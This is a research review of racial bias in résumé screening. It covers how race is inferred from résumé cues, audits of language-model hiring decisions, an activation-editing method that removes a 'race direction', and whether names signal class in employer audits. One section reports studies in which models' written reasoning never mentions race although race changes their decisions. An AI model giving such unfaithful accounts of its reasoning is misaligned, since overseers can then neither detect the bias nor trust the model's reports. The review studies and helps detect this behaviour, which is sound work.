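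Removing the language line is therefore not enough when the rest of the text contains strong cues. Descriptions of activities are harder to redact than a list of languages, because a program can delete a labelled field but would have to find the revealing phrases in ordinary sentences. Because the models' results varied widely on subtle cues, a test with only obvious markers would make all nine look equally good at inferring race.

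The cues had almost no effect on how the models scored the résumés in Chen and Xiao's study. Chen and Xiao estimated that any common difference between minority and Anglo versions was less than 0.13 points out of 100. When the models compared a résumé that had the extra section with one that lacked it, and were allowed to declare a tie, seven of the nine did so for at least 94% of the pairs. It isn't clear why the models in the Singapore study were more sensitive, because the two studies used different models as well as different markers.

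All the Singapore groups had win rates above 50%, partly because models seem to favour a résumé with an extra section, whatever it contains. When Chen and Xiao did not allow ties, a résumé with a section that suggested no particular group beat the version without the section 64.8% of the time, more often than any of the ethnic versions did. The differences between the Singapore groups are therefore more informative than how far each one is above 50%.

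### When models can answer "cannot tell"

Keita and colleagues tested whether language models could identify the groups in their American résumés. They gave four models 504 applications, each in full and also reduced to a title and a name, such as "Mrs. Nancy Wright". The models could choose one of six groups or answer "cannot tell".

| Intended group | Identified, name only | Identified, full profile | "Cannot tell", name only | "Cannot tell", full profile |
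|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 45.8% | 98.5% | 52.1% | 0.6% |
| White | 30.4% | 7.7% | 69.3% | 86.9% |
| Hispanic | 83.9% | 99.7% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Asian | 81.2% | 99.1% | 18.8% | 0.6% |
| Arab | 93.5% | 100.0% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| Native American | 42.3% | 48.2% | 45.8% | 46.4% |

Adding the rest of the profile to the name more than doubled the identification rate for Black applicants. This is unsurprising, because each Black version mentioned the National Society of Black Engineers or local Black professional groups, programmes related to historically Black colleges, and volunteering in the Black community. Since the full profiles included the name, the result doesn't show what models could recover from a redacted résumé.

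The White versions mentioned a university alumni network, local volunteer mentoring and "majority-population institutions". This text made White applicants harder to identify. When models guessed a group from the name alone, they were right about 99% of the time for White applicants. With the full profile, they guessed a group in only 13% of cases and were right in 59% of those.

Keita and colleagues conclude that models read the White versions as unmarked, meaning that nothing in them suggests a particular group. This matters for redaction because a real Black applicant's résumé can be unmarked too. A model that treats marked résumés differently would then treat that applicant like most White applicants.

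A model may answer "cannot tell" even when it has some information about race, because the answer depends on how confident the model must be before it names a group. The prompt can change that threshold. The Singapore prompt pushed models to guess, while this one allowed them to say they couldn't tell.

### Why a missing marker is weak evidence

A marker can be strong evidence of race when it is present and almost no evidence when it is absent. Suppose 1,000 college graduates apply for a job, 200 of them are Black, and 10% of the Black graduates and 0.5% of the others attended a historically Black college. These percentages are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

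| College | Black applicants | Other applicants | Share who are Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historically Black college | 20 | 4 | 83% |
| Any other college | 180 | 796 | 18% |

Without knowing the college, a reader would put the chance that an applicant is Black at 20%. A degree from a historically Black college raises that estimate to 83%. A degree from any other college lowers it only to 18%, because 90% of the Black graduates attended those other colleges.

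The same result follows from multiplying odds. Attending a historically Black college is 20 times as common among the Black applicants as among the others (10% against 0.5%), so it multiplies the odds that an applicant is Black by 20. Attending any other college is 0.90 times as common (90% against 99.5%), so it hardly changes the odds.

Adding more markers of this kind identifies more Black applicants, but can still miss most of them. Suppose there are five, each as common as the college in the example and independent of the others within each group. About 41% of Black applicants would have at least one. If a reader labelled everyone with a marker as Black, about 80% of those labels would be right, but the reader would miss the other 59% of Black applicants. An applicant with none of the five would still have a 13% chance of being Black. Real markers also tend to occur together, which would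 bring the share with at least one below 41%. For example, someone who attended a historically Black college is probably more likely to have joined a historically Black fraternity.

In the constructed experiments, researchers put markers on every résumé that was meant to suggest a group. The scores therefore measure whether a model can interpret these markers when an applicant has them, but many of an employer's actual applicants have none.

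The value of each marker also varies by country. The language line worked so well in Singapore partly because the researchers gave each of the main ethnic groups its own language. In the United States, languages could help identify many Hispanic and some Asian applicants. Apart from exceptions such as Haitian Creole, they would rarely separate Black applicants from White ones, because most applicants in both groups would list only English.

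### Evidence from real résumés

Researchers seem to have done little to test how well race can be predicted from real résumés after the names are removed. One obstacle is that résumé collections rarely record race. The closest evidence concerns gender. In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) used 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight American IT firms, along with the applicants' self-reported gender.

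Men and women often apply for different jobs, so a program could predict gender by recognising occupations. To limit this, the researchers paired each man with a woman who had the same degree level and field of study, similar skills and nearly the same years of experience. They then trained a simple classifier on the words in these matched résumés. Its AUC was 0.85 with nothing removed, 0.78 after they deleted names, email addresses and web links, and 0.75 after they also deleted words such as "waitress". Deleting hobbies as well left the AUC at 0.75. A more powerful model, which read words in context, reached 0.82 on the same redacted text.

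So removing names left most of the information about gender in place. Many of the remaining clues were of the same kinds as in the constructed experiments. "Eagle" and "scout" were among the words most predictive of men, and "ballet" and "Wellesley", a women's college, were among those most predictive of women. Greek letters, which appear in the names of fraternities and sororities, were also predictive. A hiring model can learn to use such clues. According to *The Resume Paradox* (2023), a screening tool that Amazon developed penalised résumés that named women's colleges.

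Colleges and memberships could reveal race in the same way, but these figures for gender can't be applied to race. The matched sample was half men and half women, while Black applicants are usually a minority, and nobody knows whether racial differences in wording are as widespread as gender differences. Constructed résumés may also exaggerate how much hobbies reveal. In the Singapore study, hobbies noticeably improved the recovery of gender even when all the other markers were present, but removing them from the real résumés made almost no difference, perhaps because few applicants list hobbies as stereotypical as the ones researchers choose.

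Another gap in the evidence is whether a place of work reveals race. Neither study could show this, because almost all of the résumés that Keita and colleagues used have "Company Name" in place of each employer, and in the Singapore experiment all variants of a résumé had the same employers. Some workplaces probably do reveal race. A series of jobs in one neighbourhood suggests where an applicant lives, even after the hiring employer has deleted the address, and some organisations mainly serve one ethnic community.

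### Writing style

A reader might also infer race from how an applicant writes. Parasurama and Sedoc note that the more powerful model can use style and meaning as well as individual words, so style could partly explain its success on the redacted IT résumés. However, their test doesn't separate style from content, and it concerns gender, not race.

Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, studied résumés written by language models instead of applicants. They combined 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching service with 40 names, half German and half Turkish, and asked several models to write a résumé for each combination. They then deleted the names, replaced gendered job titles with neutral forms, and trained a classifier on the remaining words.

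The classifier could barely tell which résumés the models had written for Turkish names, with an AUC between 0.50, the same as guessing, and 0.58. For gender, its AUC reached 0.915 with Google's Gemini. The main clue to gender was a harmless-looking choice between words for "specialist". The models used the neutral "Fachkraft" more often for women, while ChatGPT more often used the grammatically masculine "Fachmann" for men. In ChatGPT's résumés, the most frequent clue to ethnicity was the word for "mother tongue", mostly in the phrase "Turkish (mother tongue)", which is more a stated fact about language than a matter of style.

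These results suggest that if an applicant gives a model their name when asking for help with a résumé, the text may reveal their gender even after an employer removes the name. They don't show whether people of different ethnic groups write their own résumés differently.

### What redaction costs

An employer could delete every entry that might reveal race, but many of those entries are also qualifications, such as Marcus Jean-Baptiste's degree and his Haitian Creole. Running a professional society is evidence of leadership.

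Parasurama and Sedoc measured this trade-off for gender. They deleted increasing numbers of the words that best predicted gender, up to 40,000, and used a separate model to predict which applicants the firms had called back. They reduced the AUC for gender from 0.82 to about 0.7 without making the callback predictions less accurate. Deleting more words made those predictions worse, and deleting all 40,000 lowered the AUC for gender to 0.54, close to guessing.

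The true trade-off may be less favourable than this, because the researchers did not retrain the gender classifier after deleting words, and a new one might have found clues that the old one did not use. It is also unclear how much of the lost accuracy matters. The callback model learned from the firms' past decisions, so if those decisions favoured men, some of the lost accuracy was in reproducing that preference.

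Deleting only the entries that suggest race affects applicants unevenly. An applicant who was president of a local chapter of the National Society of Black Engineers would lose evidence of leadership, while someone who ran a university alumni network would keep it. Deleting all memberships treats both applicants alike but discards more information. A third option is to keep the achievement and remove the racial marker, for example by writing "president of a local engineering society". This takes more judgement than deleting a field, and the person rewriting the entry has to see the original.

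Keita and colleagues, citing a 2016 study by Kang and colleagues, note that some minority applicants already remove or reword memberships on their résumés to avoid discrimination. Researchers call this résumé whitening. It makes the remaining markers less informative. In the earlier example, 10% of the 200 Black applicants and 0.5% of the 800 others belong to a Black professional society. If every member lists the membership, 20 of the 24 people who do so are Black, or 83%. If half of the Black members leave it out, the figure falls to 10 of 14, or 71%, and 190 of the 200 Black applicants list no such membership.

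Whitening also affects audits, because an auditor who identifies Black applicants by their memberships would count the ten who removed theirs in the comparison group. If they did so because they feared discrimination, the group counted as Black would be missing some of the applicants who most expected unfair treatment.

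## Testing whether a language model acts on inferred race

A language model can recognise an applicant's race without using it in its decision. In Chen and Xiao's Sydney experiment, the models correctly identified the race of every applicant with explicit cues, but the cues hardly changed the scores the models gave. To find out whether a model uses race, researchers have to change something and see whether the decision changes.

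The simpler test changes one cue in the application. An auditor could take Marcus Jean-Baptiste's application, replace Florida A&M with Florida State, and have the model evaluate both versions. If the model consistently prefers one college across many applications, the college must be the cause, because nothing else differs. But a college's name carries several kinds of information, and this test can't show which kind affected the model's evaluation.

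The other test changes the model's internal representation of race instead of the application. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers try to find the part of the activations that represents race, neutralise it, and see whether a gap between groups disappears. Outside researchers can do this only with models whose weights are public.

Changing activations shows how a feature can affect a model's decisions, but the feature may have less effect in practice. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found a pattern of activations that tracks a model's estimate of a person's expertise. Adding this pattern while a small model, Gemma-2-2B, screened résumés raised its hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 24.8%. But hiring rates did not differ significantly between names that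 suggested different races. It therefore makes sense to use the first test to look for a gap before using the second to explain it.

### Gaps that appear with realistic prompts

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used both tests. They gave models real résumés from IT workers, changed the names and pronouns to suggest Black or White men or women, and asked whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

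An audit that uses only a short, generic prompt can miss racial gaps in interview rates that appear when the prompt has more detail. With the generic prompt, the gap was 2 percentage points or less for every model, averaged over the four instructions. When the researchers added job locations and text about company culture from Meta's careers page, the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 points to almost 12, in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of about 7 to 9 points in the same direction.

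The gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted the passages from Meta's text that praise diversity and might have encouraged the models to favour Black applicants. Text from General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps in favour of Black applicants.

Human employers in similar experiments have usually favoured White applicants. Older language models sometimes did too. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names, while models released since July 2024 either showed no gap or favoured Black names. The models that Karvonen and Marks tested date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may show gaps of a different size.

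### What models write about their decisions

Reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, can't replace these experiments, because that reasoning may not mention race even when race affects the answer. When Karvonen and Marks asked for brief reasoning along with Meta's text, the gap mostly disappeared. It returned, at about 5 to 8 points, when they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. They searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, but neither method found any mention of race or gender.

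They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signals changed. Again, those signals never appeared in its reasoning. In one case, the model accepted "Tamika Williams", citing her transferable military IT experience, and rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly on the grounds that his experience was mostly military. Each explanation sounds reasonable by itself. This pair differs in gender as well as race, so it doesn't show which one changed the decision.

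Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on résumés from the same collection. Five of them favoured Black-sounding names by about 3 to 5 points, usually without citing race as a reason. The researchers counted an influence as unstated even if the model cited it in up to 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

Grok 4.1 Fast cited one race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, while GPT-4.1 cited it in 6%. But a mention doesn't show that race affected the decision. When assessing loans, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues also warn that their check misses explanations that cite a proxy, such as an activity associated with one group.

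Models' stated reasons can be misleading outside hiring too. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* describes models that give reasons for answering "yes" both when asked whether X is bigger than Y and when asked whether Y is bigger than X. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* finds only a moderate correlation, below 0.6, between bias in models' reasoning and bias in their answers. A model's stated reasons can sometimes reveal that it used race, but they can't show that it didn't.

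### The college test

Karvonen and Marks tested whether models also react to race when the name doesn't reveal it. They used anonymised résumés and added one line, such as "Active Member, Howard University Alumni Tech Network". The line named Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, to suggest a Black applicant, and Georgetown University or Emory University, which are predominantly White, to suggest a White one. The two sets match by city, with Howard and Georgetown in Washington and Morehouse and Emory in Atlanta.

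With Meta's text in the prompt, all four open-weight models favoured the historically Black colleges. The table averages the published results over the four anti-discrimination instructions. A positive gap means the model favoured Howard and Morehouse. The "edit" is the internal change explained in the next part.

| Model | Gap before edit (points) | Gap after edit (points) | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
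|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.3 | 0.3 | 82% | 81% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 7.6 | −2.1 | 54% | 69% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 2.6 | 1.0 | 84% | 88% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 7.6 | −1.0 | 58% | 51% |

The researchers also tried the edit in a second difficult setting, with names on the résumés, General Motors' text and the instruction to accept only the top 10%. There it reduced average gaps of 2.5 to 5.8 points to less than 1 point, but with one of the four instructions, Gemma-3 12B preferred Georgetown and Emory by 4.5 points after the edit.

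### How the edit works

The edit relies on a "race direction", a pattern in the activations along which prompts about Black and White people differ. Karvonen and Marks did not compute it from résumés. They used invented descriptions of decisions, such as whether to grant someone credit, from earlier research by Tamkin and colleagues. At each layer of the model, the calculation has four steps:

1. Average the activations over all prompts about White people, giving a list of numbers r₊, and over all prompts about Black people, giving r₋.
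2. Subtract one average from the other, and divide each number in the result by its standard deviation σ, so that numbers which always vary widely don't dominate. Scale the result to length 1. This is the race direction, u.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along this direction: b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u). The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products, which measures how far a list of numbers extends along u.
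4. While the model reads a résumé, replace each activation v with v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

The last step, called affine concept editing, gives every applicant the same position along the race direction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Suppose prompts about White people average 7 along the direction and prompts about Black people average 3. Activations at 6.5 and 2 would both move to the midpoint, 5. Setting the position to zero is simpler, but it stopped the Gemma-3 models from giving valid answers in early trials.

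Karvonen and Marks computed a gender direction in the same way and edited both directions together, at every layer and for every word. This reduced general ability slightly, with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, falling by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

### Does the edit remove race or class?

The colleges differ in more than race. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can also signal prestige, among other things, and that they can't definitively isolate race as the cause of the gap. Their strongest evidence, they say, is that a race direction learned from unrelated data greatly reduces it. The argument can be set out in four premises:

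1. The two versions of each résumé differ only in the college, so the college causes the gap.
2. The race direction comes from prompts that have nothing to do with these colleges.
3. Moving activations to the midpoint of that direction removes what the model has inferred about race, and little else that affects the decision.
4. After the edit, the gap nearly disappears.

The conclusion is that the models preferred Howard and Morehouse because of race. The experiment's design supports the first two premises, and its results support the fourth. The reply also rules out explanations unrelated to anything in the race direction. If a model had preferred Howard for the reputation of its engineering department, for example, the edit should not have changed that preference.

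The third premise is the weak one, because the race direction contains whatever differs, on average, between the two sets of prompts. Karvonen and Marks describe the signals behind it as name-based, though the source dataset also has versions that state race outright. Names signal class as well as race. If the Black and White names suggested different class backgrounds, the direction would contain information about both race and class, and the edit would erase some of each.

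Suppose, for example, that a model used one number for race and another for class, and that prompts with White names averaged 4 units higher on race and 3 units higher on class. Ignoring the adjustment for standard deviations, the "race" direction would be (0.8, 0.6). If two colleges differed by 4 units of class and not at all in race, the edit would remove 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the class difference, leaving 2.56 units. The gap between the colleges would then shrink by about a third even in a model whose decisions depended only on class, and a researcher might wrongly attribute the change to race.

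The same arithmetic gives some support to Karvonen and Marks, because their edit removed most of the gap in three of the four models and more than half in the other. To remove 90% of a pure class gap in the example, the direction would need a weight of about 0.95 on class, so it would mainly represent class, not race. However, the researchers edited every layer, so partial removals could add up. A model might also have a single feature that responds to both race and class instead of separate representations of each. Erasing that feature would close the gap, but it would be misleading to attribute the gap to race rather than class.

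The models chose Howard and Morehouse over Georgetown and Emory, which rank higher in the usual league tables and whose students come from richer families on average. A simple preference for prestige therefore can't explain the gap, and a class explanation would require a preference for applicants who seem less advantaged. Such a preference is plausible. When Fuentes and Mueller added a stated race or income to career questions, Gemma-2-9B's internal expertise score was high for low-income users as well as for Black and Hispanic users. If the models in the college test did value prestige, it would have hidden part of their preference for the historically Black colleges. It could also explain why two of them leaned slightly towards Georgetown and Emory after the edit, although differences this small may be chance.

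Gender is a further complication because Morehouse is a men's college and the edit erases gender as well as race. Gender probably doesn't explain the original gap, because the models tended to favour women when names revealed gender. The edit also raised Gemma-3 12B's overall interview rate by 15 points, so in that model it did more than make the two groups equal.

The result is good evidence that the college affected decisions through something the models also associate with Black and White names. That is most likely race, but the experiment doesn't separate race from class.

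### An experiment that would separate them

The most direct solution is to learn separate directions for race and class. Researchers could write prompts about Black and White people from both rich and poor families. Comparing Black and White people at the same income level would give a race direction with class held fixed, and comparing rich and poor people of the same race would give a class direction. The researchers would then repeat the college test, erasing one direction at a time. They would also erase a random direction to check that the gap doesn't shrink just because they altered the model.

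If only the race direction closes the gap, class doesn't explain it. If only the class direction does, Karvonen and Marks's conclusion is wrong. If either direction closes the gap on its own, the model probably mixes race and class.

An easier check would use the existing race direction on pairs of colleges with similar racial make-up, such as an expensive private university and a local public one, both mostly White. Any preference the model shows between them can't come from a difference in race. If the "race" edit removes that preference too, it is erasing class.

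Without access to the model's internals, researchers could also add less prestigious colleges, both historically Black and not, to the original test. If the model favors historically Black colleges at every level of prestige, prestige alone probably doesn't explain its choices. Finding colleges that match closely enough is difficult.

Fuentes and Mueller have shown that it is practical to vary race and income separately by adding short statements such as "I'm low income" to questions. In the three models they tested, stated income affected how complex the answers were, while stated race had little effect on the answers. They didn't vary income in the hiring task, so it is still unknown whether class affects these models' hiring decisions.

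### How other studies signalled race

Three other studies also change applications and examine the model's internals: *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025); *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2025); and *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026). Their results are hard to compare directly because the studies signalled race in different ways.

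| Study | Race signal in the application | Comparison used to study race inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | Names, or colleges | Invented decision prompts with name-based signals |
| Nguyen and Tan | Names; stated race in one test | Applications with different names |
| Cook and Kazinnik | Stated race, or universities | Sentences that differ only in "Black" or "white" |
| Wang and colleagues | Stated race | Résumés that differ only in stated race |

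Nguyen and Tan gave two small models short, invented profiles of university and job applicants. Google's Gemma 2B admitted 62% of university applicants with White names and 50% of equally qualified applicants with Black names. Telling the model not to discriminate widened the differences between racial groups. The researchers then searched for a "race subspace", a set of 500 directions among the model's 2,048. They chose it so that copying its contents from one applicant to another would have the same effect on the decision as swapping their names. At the best layer, the two changes led to the same decision in up to 85% of test cases.

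Replacing each applicant's values in this subspace with the average over all races reduced the researchers' measure of racial differences by 57.5% for admissions and 37.9% for hiring. Karvonen and Marks achieved larger reductions in most of their models. The class problem is at least as serious here, because the method searches for anything in a name that changes the decision. If the class that a name suggests affected Gemma's decisions, the "race" subspace would include class.

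The edit also did not transfer reliably. A subspace learned from admissions reduced the differences in hiring by 63%. But when the researchers presented the same admissions information as a bulleted list instead of sentences, the edit cut the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. Karvonen and Marks's edit still worked after a larger change, from invented scenarios to real résumés. That may be because they used larger models or a single direction for race, but nobody has compared the methods on the same model and task.

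An audit that states applicants' race can give the opposite result from one that uses names. When Nguyen and Tan removed the name from the admissions prompt and stated the applicant's race instead, Gemma accepted 57% of Black applicants and 19% of White ones, reversing the preference it had shown with names. The names may have conveyed something besides race, such as class, or an explicit mention of race may make the model compensate for discrimination.

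Cook and Kazinnik asked five open-weight models to set interest rates for 197 simulated mortgage applications. When the applications included full financial details and stated the applicant's race, the models charged Black applicants 5 to 32 basis points more on average (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). When the applications named a university instead of a race, the models charged Howard graduates 1 to 16 basis points more than Brigham Young University graduates. These two universities are a worse match than Howard and Georgetown. Brigham Young is a Mormon university in Utah, so it differs from Howard in religion and region as well as race, prestige and class.

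However, class signals in names could not affect their race direction, because they computed it from pairs of sentences that differed only in the word "Black" or "white". The direction still responded strongly when the model reached the name of the university. This suggests that the model associates these universities with race, although a model trained on ordinary text could also associate the word "Black" with class.

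Adding or subtracting the direction reduced the gaps in interest rates by about a third on average, and by up to about 70%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers adjusted only one group's applications at a time and chose the strength and sign that made the gap smallest on those same applications. Almost any change that raised or lowered interest rates could therefore have closed part of the gap. Karvonen and Marks's edit is a better test because it treats all applicants alike and its target, the midpoint, doesn't depend on the gap.

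Wang and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, with 29 models and 177 occupations. Each résumé stated the applicant's race, gender and disability status, and the models chose between two applicants at a time. Models with instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, selected Black applicants 8% more often than equally qualified White ones. The researchers also compared ten tuned models with their untuned versions. They report that tuning increased the advantage for Black applicants by 413%, which means it rose from about 2% to about 10%.

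The percentage is large partly because the untuned models chose almost at random, so much of the increase came from the models learning to do the task at all. The same training also increased the weight on qualifications such as education and experience by 235% to 352%. Relative to those qualifications, the weight on race grew by roughly 14% to 53%.

Wang and colleagues also examined the activations of tuned and untuned pairs from three of the model families, including the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo-3. They changed only the stated race and measured how far this moved the activations towards choosing that applicant. In Olmo-3, tuning shifted the effect in favour of Black applicants, most strongly in the final layer. Every résumé stated the applicant's race, so they did not test whether tuning has the same effect when a model must infer race from a name or college. Gemma's reversal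 in Nguyen and Tan's experiment is a reason not to assume that it does.

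## Names signal social class as well as race

Many audits of language models use a name to suggest an applicant's race. This method comes from correspondence audits of human employers, in which researchers send out fictitious applications that differ only in a signal, such as the name, and compare the responses. But a name can also suggest whether someone grew up rich or poor, so a difference in responses may not be entirely due to race. Nguyen and Tan found a hint of this problem in their experiment, where Gemma's preference reversed when they stated the applicant's race instead of using a name.

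### The Emily and Lakisha experiment

The best-known correspondence audit is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales and office jobs in Boston and Chicago, usually sending each employer two stronger and two weaker résumés. In each pair, one résumé had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. They assigned the names and postal addresses at random.

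Bertrand and Mullainathan chose the names using records of babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were far more common among Black babies but many people did not recognise as Black.

Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names, a callback gap of 3.2 percentage points. White names therefore received 50% more callbacks. An extra year of work experience raised the callback rate by about 0.4 points, so a White name had the same effect as about eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for applicants with White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for those with Black names.

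Because the names were assigned at random, they must have caused the gap. It is less clear what employers were reacting to. They might assume that someone called Latoya or Tyrone comes from a poor family. Bertrand and Mullainathan discuss an extreme version of this explanation, in which employers don't care about race at all and reject applicants only because their names suggest a disadvantaged background.

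The percentage of babies whose mothers had finished high school averaged about 92% across the White names, 67% across the Black men's names and 61% across the Black women's names. The lowest figure for a White name (80.7%, for Carrie) is higher than the highest for a Black name (77.3%, for Rasheed), so it is impossible to compare Black and White names in the study with the same level of mothers' education.

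Bertrand and Mullainathan therefore compared names of the same race and sex. If class explained the gap, Black women whose names suggest educated mothers should get more callbacks than other Black women. Instead, in all four groups, names that suggest more educated mothers tended to get fewer callbacks. For example, 77% of Aishas and 31% of Latonyas had a mother who had finished high school, but résumés with the name Aisha had a callback rate of 2.2%, compared with 9.1% for Latonya.

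This check could have detected only a strong relationship. Each group had at most nine names, with about 200 résumés for each woman's name and 70 for each man's. At these callback rates, chance alone would typically move the callback rate for a woman's name by nearly 2 percentage points. None of the four correlations was statistically significant, but with nine names a correlation must reach about 0.7 to be significant.

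Applicants with addresses in richer, Whiter or better-educated neighbourhoods received more callbacks, but such an address helped Black applicants no more than White ones. If Black names mainly suggested poverty, a good address should have partly corrected that impression and narrowed the racial gap in callbacks.

### A larger experiment

*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) repeated the experiment on a much larger scale, with 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, up to eight per job. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names.

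The average gap was 2.1 percentage points, or about 9% of the contact rate for Black applicants. Later papers sometimes quote a gap of 1.6 points instead. The original does not give that number as the average gap. It uses it for other quantities, including these two:

- In a model that lets the racial gap vary with other details of the application, 1.6 points is the gap for a baseline applicant, a man under 40 who lists no associate degree, clubs or pronouns. The gap is 1.4 points larger for women.
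- It is also one estimate of how much the gap varies between companies, expressed as a standard deviation. The main estimate of this variation is 1.9 points.

Companies did differ widely. The fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

Kline and colleagues also tested whether employers treated names of the same race and sex differently. They used 19 first names in each group, with about 1,100 applications per name. They found no statistically detectable differences within any group and concluded that the names mainly conveyed race and gender. This is a better test than the one from 2004 because, with this many applications, chance would typically move a name's result by only about 1.3 percentage points.

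However, comparing names within a group can't rule out every class explanation. Employers might assume that anyone with a Black name grew up poor, whether the name is Aisha or Latonya. That assumption could explain the whole gap between Black and White applicants without causing any differences among the Black names.

### What the experiment assumes

A signal of race has information equivalence if it changes what the reader believes about race and nothing else. The political scientists Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Devin Caughey set out this condition in 2018. If reading "Lakisha" instead of "Emily" also changes what an employer believes about the applicant's upbringing, the condition fails.

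An experiment can still measure the effect of race when names also signal class. Butler and Homola (2017), in *An Empirical Justification for the Use of Racially Distinctive Names*, point out that a reader may infer something from a name and then ignore it. The experiment needs readers to respond only to race, an assumption called excludability, which fails if they infer class from a name and act on it.

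An invented example shows what happens when they do act on it. Suppose an employer's callback rates are as follows:

| | Higher-class name | Lower-class name |
|---|---|---|
| White | 10% | 8% |
| Black | 8.5% | 6.5% |

White applicants have a 1.5-point advantage over Black applicants whose names signal the same class, and higher-class names have a 2-point advantage over lower-class names of the same race. An auditor who compares higher-class White names with lower-class Black names will therefore find a 3.5-point gap, and attributing all of it to race would make the effect of race look more than twice as large as it is. An auditor who compares lower-class White names with higher-class Black names will find a half-point gap in favour of Black applicants, even though this employer disadvantages them.

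The gap divides neatly here only because class has the same effect for both races. Suppose the callback rates for higher-class and lower-class Black names were 9% and 6%. The gap between the higher-class White name and the lower-class Black name would then be 4 points. Changing race first lowers the rate by 1 point, and changing class then lowers it by 3 more. Changing class first lowers it by 2 points, and changing race then lowers it by another 2. Race therefore accounts for either 1 point or 2, depending on the order, and nothing in the callback rates determines which is right. The effect of class could easily differ by race in practice, since Bertrand and Mullainathan found that résumé quality mattered more for White applicants than for Black ones.

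### What people infer from names

Names contain information about class. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, cites the economists Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt, who found in Californian birth records that distinctively Black names were more common in poorer areas and among less educated parents. According to Butler and Homola, Fryer and Levitt also argue that names make no difference to many later outcomes once the analysis accounts for people's circumstances at birth. But several later studies that controlled for background found sizeable effects.

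Fryer and Levitt's argument is consistent with the audits, because someone who receives fewer callbacks may still end up in much the same position by applying for more jobs or finding work through friends. But their evidence about parents shows that an employer who guessed class from a name would often have some basis for it.

Employers may also guess class from names less accurately than birth records would allow. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) measured these perceptions in five surveys of 11,530 people in the United States, covering 1,000 combinations of first and last names. An earlier survey by Landgrave and Weller covered only 12 names, all men's.

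In three of the five surveys, people guessed the education and income of someone with a given name. They gave lower estimates for Black names than for White and Asian names, and the lowest for Hispanic names. In a fourth survey, people described the social class they associated with each name, and again ranked most Black names below most White ones.

The fifth survey also stated the person's education. Respondents still judged Black people to be of a lower class than White people when both had a high school diploma or both had a bachelor's degree from a state university. The difference was much smaller, but still present, when both had a degree from an Ivy League university.

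These results show that the names fail the test of information equivalence, at least when people are asked about class. An employer skimming résumés may not think about class at all. Respondents to the first three surveys answered questions about race before those about education and income, which may have encouraged them to rely on racial stereotypes. Respondents to the fourth answered questions only about class, and the pattern was similar, so the order of the questions probably doesn't explain the results.

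The first three surveys also suggest that comparing names within a racial group could easily miss an effect of class. Of the 40 first names in those surveys, only seven differed significantly from their group's average in perceived education, and only five in perceived income. Most of the Black names therefore gave a similar impression of class, and the larger differences were between racial groups. The fourth survey, which used many more first names, found a wide range of perceived class within each group.

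Class also affects whether people recognise a name as Black. Gaddis used New York birth records to choose names, then asked 7,881 people what race they associated with them. For both DaQuan and Jabari, about 92% of the mothers were Black, but 13% of the DaQuans' mothers had attended college, compared with 57% of the Jabaris'. People identified Black names as Black 91.8% of the time when the names were in the lowest quarter for mothers' education, but only 59.5% of the time when they were in the highest quarter. A large difference remained after Gaddis allowed for how common each name was among Black families.

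If employers recognise higher-class Black names as Black less often, an effect of race can look like an effect of class. Suppose the callback rate is 3 percentage points lower for applicants whom employers believe to be Black, and class has no effect. An audit would find a gap of about 2.8 points using lower-class Black names that employers recognise as Black 91.8% of the time, and about 1.8 points using higher-class Black names that they recognise 59.5% of the time. The higher-class names would do about a point better only because fewer employers recognised them as Black.

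### Whether people act on what they infer

Butler and Homola tested this using an earlier audit of state legislators. In that audit, Butler sent 6,951 emails asking for information, using 123 names. White legislators replied less often to Black and Latino names than to White ones. This might be because legislators prefer to help people who can vote for them or donate money, and assume that Black and Latino constituents are less likely to do either.

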